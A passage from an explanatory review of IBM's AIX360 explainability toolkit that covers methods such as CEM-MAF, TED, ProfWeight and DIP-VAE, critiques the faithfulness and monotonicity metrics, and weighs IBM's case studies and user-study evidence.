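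γ Σ_i max{g_i(original) − g_i(new), 0} + β‖g(new)‖₁

The first penalises removing attributes, and the second penalises adding many. An image-generating network produces the new picture so that it still looks like a real face. For pertinent positives, CEM-MAF keeps as few patches of the original photograph as possible.

On photographs of celebrities, CEM-MAF selected 16 patches on average, and these always preserved the model's answer. LIME highlighted 75 patches, which preserved the answer only 30 percent of the time. But the test favours CEM-MAF, because LIME is designed to show which patches mattered and doesn't guarantee that they are enough to preserve the answer.

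The pertinent negatives depend heavily on the settings. In one example, the model classified a face as a young, smiling man. CEM-MAF explained this by adding brown hair, makeup and a fringe, which turned him into an older, smiling woman. With a different setting, it added just one attribute, and the result was a young man who wasn't smiling. Both contrasts are valid, but they explain different aspects of the classification, and the viewer can't choose between them.

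CEM-MAF can also remove features from an image, because its rule against doing so is only a penalty. In another example, it changed a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe. It can mention only attributes on its list, which had 11 entries for the celebrity photographs, so no pertinent negative would reveal it if the model relied on the background.

Luss and colleagues also surveyed 200 people online, who preferred pertinent negatives to the other explanations. The survey asked how well people felt they understood the model, and that feeling is easier to produce than actual understanding.

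### Taught reasons: TED

TED needs training data that includes the features, the correct answer and a reason for that answer. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare this to training a new loan officer, who learns from a supervisor which applications to reject and what reason to give.

AIX360 includes a simple version of TED that joins each answer and its reason into one label, such as "reject: insufficient salary", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these labels. For a new case, it splits the predicted label back into an answer and a reason. This works with almost any classifier. TED can only give reasons that appear in its training data, so an auditor can list every possible explanation.

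Hind and colleagues tested TED on noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules supplied the best move and one of four reasons for it. TED got both right 96.3 percent of the time. Learning the reasons also raised its accuracy on the moves alone from 96.5 to 97.4 percent.

On the FICO loan data, TED gave the right reason 99.4 percent of the time, but this figure means little. The data contained no reasons, so the researchers took them from two rules and changed every outcome that disagreed with those rules. The rules were only 72 percent accurate, so the researchers must have changed about 28 percent of the outcomes. TED then had to rediscover two simple rules in data that followed them. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may be artificially high.

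AIX360's employee-retention dataset has the same weakness. It contains 10,000 invented employees with eight features:

- position
- organisation
- potential
- performance rating
- trend in that rating
- competitiveness of salary
- time at the company
- time in the current position

IBM wrote 25 rules based on common reasons for leaving, such as uncompetitive pay or a long wait for promotion. The rules determine whether each employee is at risk of leaving, and the rule's number serves as the explanation. The dataset is useful for learning how to run TED, but it can't show whether real personnel specialists would give reasons consistent enough for a model to learn.

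In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Codella, Hind and colleagues later applied more sophisticated versions of TED to harder problems, chemical odours and skin cancer, and found that models could reliably learn explanations there too. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) added a method for training data in which some explanations are missing, which is useful because writing a reason for every example is the main burden of using TED.

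The more serious objection is that the reasons TED gives may not be the actual causes of the model's predictions. Suppose that most applicants whom officers rejected for "insufficient salary" lived in one district. The classifier could learn to use the district and still return "insufficient salary" with excellent measured accuracy. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that TED tries to replicate how a human expert reasons and doesn't probe the model. That may satisfy a loan officer checking that a recommendation fits the bank's policy, but it shouldn't satisfy a regulator looking for discrimination.

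### A better simple model: ProfWeight

Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues introduced ProfWeight in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (2018). It takes an accurate neural network, a labelled training set and a simpler type of model, such as a small decision tree, and works in three steps:

1. Attach a probe to each layer of the network. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict the answer from that layer's output alone.
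2. Record how confident each probe is in the correct answer for every training example. The basic version turns these confidences into a weight, using the area under the curve they trace from a chosen middle layer to the last.
3. Train the simple model again, with each example counting in proportion to its weight.

An example that the network can classify from its early layers gets a high weight. If the probes' confidences were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the weight would be around 0.8. An example that only the last layer gets right might have confidences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and a weight of around 0.3. The idea is that a simple model can't learn the hardest examples, so it does better when its training emphasises the rest.

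However, the hard examples may be unusual people, such as loan applicants with uncommon financial histories. A bank that trained its simple model this way could improve its average accuracy while doing worse for those applicants, so it would need to check their results separately. ProfWeight also produces only a model, with no further explanation, so the result is only as readable as the type of model the user chose.

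### Learned features: DIP-VAE

DIP-VAE searches unlabelled images for a few separate factors, such as size or darkness, that explain how the images differ. *Latent Variable Modeling for Generative Concept Representations and Deep Generative Models* (2018) notes that most earlier methods needed some labels for such factors, and that real datasets rarely have these labels.

The starting point is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The numbers are the factors. In an ordinary VAE one number may mix several properties, so that changing it makes an object both larger and darker. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), added a term to discourage this. DIP-VAE maximises:

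(rebuilding accuracy) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − λ · D(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here x is an image and z is its set of factors. The first two terms are the ordinary VAE objective. KL measures how far the distribution of factors inferred for one image, q(z|x), is from a reference distribution, p(z), in which all the factors are independent. The new term, D, measures how far the distribution of factors across all the images is from p(z), and λ sets its weight.

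In practice D is a penalty on covariance, which measures whether two factors tend to rise and fall together. *Disentanglement Challenge* (2019) describes two versions, which calculate the covariance differently. Both push the covariance between factors towards zero and each factor's variance towards one. This doesn't guarantee independence, since two factors can have zero covariance and still be related, for example if one depends on the square of the other.

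The factors also come without names, so someone has to vary each one, look at how the rebuilt images change and decide whether the change means anything. Luss and colleagues did this for CEM-MAF with photographs of skin lesions, and settled on ten factors corresponding to size, roundness, darkness and how clearly defined the border was. With those as attributes, CEM-MAF could explain that the model called one lesion a melanoma because it wasn't rounder. The model would have classified a rounder version as a nevus, an ordinary mole. This fits what doctors know, since melanomas tend to be asymmetrical.

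## Scoring explanations and the evidence from use

AIX360 includes two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity, which score an explanation without a human reader. Both work only on local explanations that give each feature an importance, which make up the one leaf of the decision tree that contains CEM and SHAP. The metrics can't score a past applicant picked by ProtoDash, a rule from BRCG or a reason from TED, so they can't help a bank decide which of these kinds of explanation to give a customer. Arya and colleagues call the metrics proxies and say that the gold standard is typically human evaluation.

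### How the two metrics work

Faithfulness rests on the idea that a model should become less confident when it loses an important feature. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the metric relies on a "no information" base value, as CEM does. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Replace the feature with its base value and leave the others alone.
2. Record p, the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
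3. Restore the feature before moving on to the next.

The score compares the list of importances, θ, with the list of probabilities, p:

faithfulness = −ρ(θ, p)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The minus sign reverses it because removing an important feature should leave a low probability, so a perfect score is 1.

Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in its answer, and an explanation gives three features these importances:

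| Feature | Importance | p after removal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each removal lowers the probability by exactly the feature's importance, so the explanation scores 1. Reversing the importances, so that the least influential feature ranks first, gives a score of about −0.97.

However, a correlation does not depend on scale. Importances of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21 would also score exactly 1 here, although a loan applicant would conclude from them that the three features mattered about equally.

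Monotonicity instead starts with every feature at its base value, then restores the features that supposedly had a positive effect, from least to most important. The explanation passes if the probability never falls. This is a weak test of a ranking, because if each feature can only raise the probability, every order passes, including the reverse of the correct one.

### A good explanation with the worst possible score

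Removing one feature at a time gives misleading results when two features can substitute for each other. For example, a model might output 0.8 if A or B is present and add 0.1 if C is present, so its output with all three is 0.9.

SHAP would divide this using Shapley values, which average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could arrive. A and B get 0.4 each and C gets 0.1. That seems a fair account, since A and B do the same job and C does much less. These are the results of the single removals:

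| Feature | Shapley value | p after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Only removing C has any effect, so the faithfulness score is −1, the worst possible. An explanation that gave A and B zero importance and C 0.1 would score a perfect 1.

The explanation satisfies monotonicity. The probability goes from 0 to 0.1 when C is added back, rises to 0.9 with A, and stays there with B. But every other order passes too, so the metric can't distinguish the fair explanation from a bad one.

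This is a serious problem for a toolkit whose main example is lending, because loan data often contain several features that measure much the same thing.

### Base values and unrealistic inputs

Both metrics also depend on a base value that the user must supply. The original 2018 version of faithfulness didn't need one. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), that version was for self-explaining neural networks, which attach a coefficient to each feature, and it removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. AIX360's version works with other classifiers, but only if the user can choose a value that represents "no information".

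The choice of base value can decide the result. Suppose a bank scores an explanation of a loan decision using the average as the base value, and the applicant has average debt. Replacing that debt with the average changes nothing, so debt looks irrelevant even if the model relies on it heavily. If the bank uses zero instead, the replacement removes the applicant's debt, and debt may look decisive.

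Replacing features one by one also creates inputs that could never occur. An applicant might end up with no credit accounts and a long record of payments on them. The model was not trained on any such applicant, so its output may mean little. Monotonicity is more prone to this problem because it starts from an input made entirely of base values.

One remedy is to remove the features from the training data and retrain the model. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new model rather than the one that made the decision. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) add in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated.

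### Tests of the metrics themselves

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether faithfulness gives consistent results on images. Two of the team worked at IBM. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and used four methods to score how much each pixel mattered. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines without using any information about the network. They calculated faithfulness on 10,000 test images, using 100 randomly chosen pixels and two replacement colours, the average and a random one.

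The average score was close to zero for every method, and the ranking of the methods varied from image to image. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.18, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time and 0 means chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Switching between the two replacements also changed the ranking.

The near-zero averages are probably also due to redundancy. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, and a network rarely depends on any one of them. The problem should be smaller for a loan application with 23 features. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the result as proof that such metrics can be unreliable rather than that they always are.

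Liu and colleagues tested the metrics on invented data with a few features. Because they knew exactly how the features were related, they could replace a feature with the value to expect given the others, which avoids an arbitrary base value. They also included random importances as a control. These are some of the scores for a neural network whose features were moderately correlated:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
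|---|---|---|
| Random importances | 0.002 | 0.525 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 |

Faithfulness clearly separates LIME and SHAP from random numbers. Monotonicity scores barely differ, and LIME's is slightly worse than chance. The breakDown method had the best monotonicity score, although its importances were the furthest from the true Shapley values. Liu and colleagues define monotonicity as the share of neighbouring features in the ranking whose effects come in the right order. AIX360 uses a pass-or-fail version, so their figures don't apply to it directly, but that version still has the weakness described above.

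Faithfulness fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's score dropped by as much as 90 percent when the correlation was almost perfect. It is hard to know whether the explanations or the metric got worse, because replacing a feature with its expected value barely changes it when the other features predict it almost perfectly. Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable first check on a model with a few fairly independent features, but not much use elsewhere. Liu and colleagues say that human trials are the only foolproof way to evaluate explanations.

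### Perturbation curves for language models

ICX360, IBM's 2025 toolkit for language models, has neither of the old metrics. The only evaluation class that Wei and colleagues describe draws perturbation curves. It removes the piece of the prompt that the explanation ranks as most important, then the top two, then the top three, and plots how far the model's output has moved from the original after each step. A good explanation produces a curve that rises quickly.

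Cumulative removal copes better with redundancy. This is how far the output falls in the example with A, B and C:

| Features removed | Fair ranking (A, B, C) | Bad ranking (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The fair ranking scores better overall, but it would score worse if the test stopped after one removal. The result therefore depends on where the curve stops, especially for a long document that repeats the same fact several times. The base value is also less of a problem for text, because one can delete a sentence, though what remains may read oddly.

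Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, used these curves to evaluate MExGen, the ICX360 method that scores pieces of a prompt by removing them and seeing how the output changes. They tested it on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia passages, with four language models and 500 to 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset. They stopped the curves at the point where 20 percent of the tokens had been removed and compared the areas under them.

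All three versions of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP, an existing adaptation of SHAP for text, in seven of the eight combinations, even though PartitionSHAP was given at least as many calls to the model. The largest gap was for Llama-3 answering questions, where the best version of MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. In the eighth combination, PartitionSHAP led by 33.2 to 32.1.

The researchers also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary the models had just written. MExGen's best version always beat these self-explanations. With Granite 3.3, an IBM model, it scored about twice as high when it could use the model's probabilities. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3, its lead on one dataset was only 14.1 to 13.5. These comparisons favor MExGen, because both MExGen and the test judge a passage's importance by deleting text.

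The human study is more revealing. It was an online survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. They saw news articles with summaries by a small model called DistilBART, and compared pairs of explanations displayed as coloured highlights. For each pair, they chose the one that better explained how the model had produced the summary. The survey covered two versions of MExGen, called C-LIME and L-SHAP, and PartitionSHAP. Set beside the automated scores for the same model and dataset, the results look like this:

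| Method | Area under the curve | Position in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHAP | 13.8 | Last |
| C-LIME | 13.6 | First |
| PartitionSHAP | 9.4 | Second |

The survey results do not seem to support Monteiro Paes and colleagues' conclusion that the survey agrees with the automated evaluation. The only statistically significant difference in the survey was between C-LIME and L-SHAP, whose automated scores are almost the same. People did not reliably prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP, although the two methods' curves are far apart in the automated evaluation.

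The survey also compared two ways for MExGen to measure changes in the output. One uses the model's probabilities, and the researchers recommend it wherever possible, based on the automated tests. The other compares only the texts. Participants judged the text comparison more faithful by 57 to 35 percent. The researchers rightly point out that the survey measured how faithful an explanation seemed, which may differ from how faithful it was. The survey therefore can't confirm or refute the curves.

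A third approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this with MExGen, using another language model as the predictor. It saw a passage, a question and a small model's answer, and had to predict the small model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions and three small models, these explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions by the following amounts:

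| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MExGen, most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| MExGen, most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Model's justification after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words were nearly useless, which counts against refining explanations to that level. MExGen's sentences were more useful than the models' after-the-fact justifications, but step-by-step reasoning was more useful than both. Much of that advantage came from information about the passage rather than about the model. One model's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about that model by 24.0 points and about the other two by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth leave open whether people would benefit similarly.

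### IBM's cases

The best evidence about people using AIX360's algorithms comes from FICO's credit challenge, whose data the toolkit's loan demo also uses. In their 2022 look-back, Arya and colleagues report that an IBM team entered a BRCG model with two rules, each with three conditions. The model was 72 percent accurate, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind.

FICO showed the entrants' explanations, without the models' predictions, to data scientists who knew the field and asked them to work out what each model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70 percent of the score and their speed for 30 percent, and IBM's entry came first.

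This is a good test because it measured what people could do with an explanation, and because IBM didn't run it. It shows that a very short set of rules can be easy to follow and lose little accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how BRCG compares with other ways of finding short rules, since FICO never disclosed the scores. Asking people to predict the output quickly also favours any model that fits on two lines. The judges were data scientists, so the result doesn't show that a rejected applicant would find the rules helpful.

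The other cases are IBM's own accounts of work with organisations it doesn't name. A chip manufacturer was using a model to estimate quality during etching, because direct measurement could take days and needed tools that cost millions of dollars. Its engineers wanted a small decision tree, a kind of model they were used to reading. ProfWeight improved such a tree's performance by about 13 percent. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. After an engineer began to control some of these more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 percent.

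That is the only case in which someone acted on an explanation and measured the outcome. A feature can help a model predict quality without affecting it, so the rise in yield is useful evidence that at least some of these features did affect quality. But Arya and colleagues mention no comparison group, and other changes at the plant could have contributed. It is also unclear whether the engineers needed ProfWeight to find these features, since an ordinary decision tree might have identified the same ones.

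The IT division of another company used a model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was nearly 95 percent accurate, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80 percent of CEM's explanations of those mistakes reasonable, compared with 40 percent for an earlier method similar to LIME. The company then built CEM into its cloud management platform.

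The improvement is large, though Arya and colleagues don't say how many explanations the experts saw or whether they knew which method had produced them. An explanation can also seem "reasonable" without being correct. The experts said the explanations helped them trust the system, mostly by showing that its mistakes were acceptable, but more trust is only good if the system deserves it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations made more than 1,500 participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, even when the decisions were wrong.

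The remaining two cases are about education. The bank team with the four questions tried AIX360's methods on tables, images and text. The toolkit covered all the team's questions, but this is less surprising because, as Arya and colleagues learned, it had inspired some of them. A large group from a financial regulator also asked IBM to help decide how to update the regulator's rules on explanations. The group hoped to base future rules on some of the techniques, but the look-back reports no resulting rule.

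### Does the taxonomy help anyone choose?

These cases support BRCG, ProfWeight and CEM to different degrees, but none tests the 2019 paper's central claim that a taxonomy helps people find the right kind of explanation. Testing it would require comparing people who use the tree to choose methods with people who choose without it.

*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021), an outside review, scored explanation toolkits against a list of requirements. AIX360 met at least one requirement in every category. The review credits its tutorials with showing which method may suit which user, but didn't test whether users then choose well.

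Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that people can't reliably choose an explanation technique. Most explanation tools require someone to pick one, but users start with a question in ordinary language and usually lack the knowledge to match it to a technique. Developers know the techniques but may not know what the user wants to find out. The software can't detect a wrong choice because it never receives the user's question.

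This directly challenges the decision tree, which leaves the translation to a person. Starting from a list of questions may not solve the problem either. Liao, a co-author of AIX360, helped compile a well-known bank of questions that users ask about AI, but Vlases and Morrison cite a later study in which people found some of those questions hard to tell apart. Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model select the technique based on the user's question, and they sketch a version for medical images with four techniques.

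Their argument is plausible, but they report no experiment of their own. They call for studies of whether users choose badly and of how their system compares with a plain menu of techniques. They still considered both questions open in August 2026, seven years after IBM published its tree.

Some recent user studies show people several kinds of explanation without asking them to choose the one they need. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, gave ten novices and ten experts the same three explanations, either one after another or all together. User studies of any sort are rare in explainable AI. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 of them, or 0.7 percent, included one. They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some.

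A fair test of the taxonomy would be relatively easy to run. Data scientists could choose explanations for several consumers based on written descriptions, with half of the data scientists also given the taxonomy's tree. Real loan officers or applicants could then try to use the chosen explanations. The test should measure how well they do, not which explanation they like. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) found that participants in an experiment about a self-driving car rated plain-language explanations as more usable but understood the car's decisions better from a decision tree.
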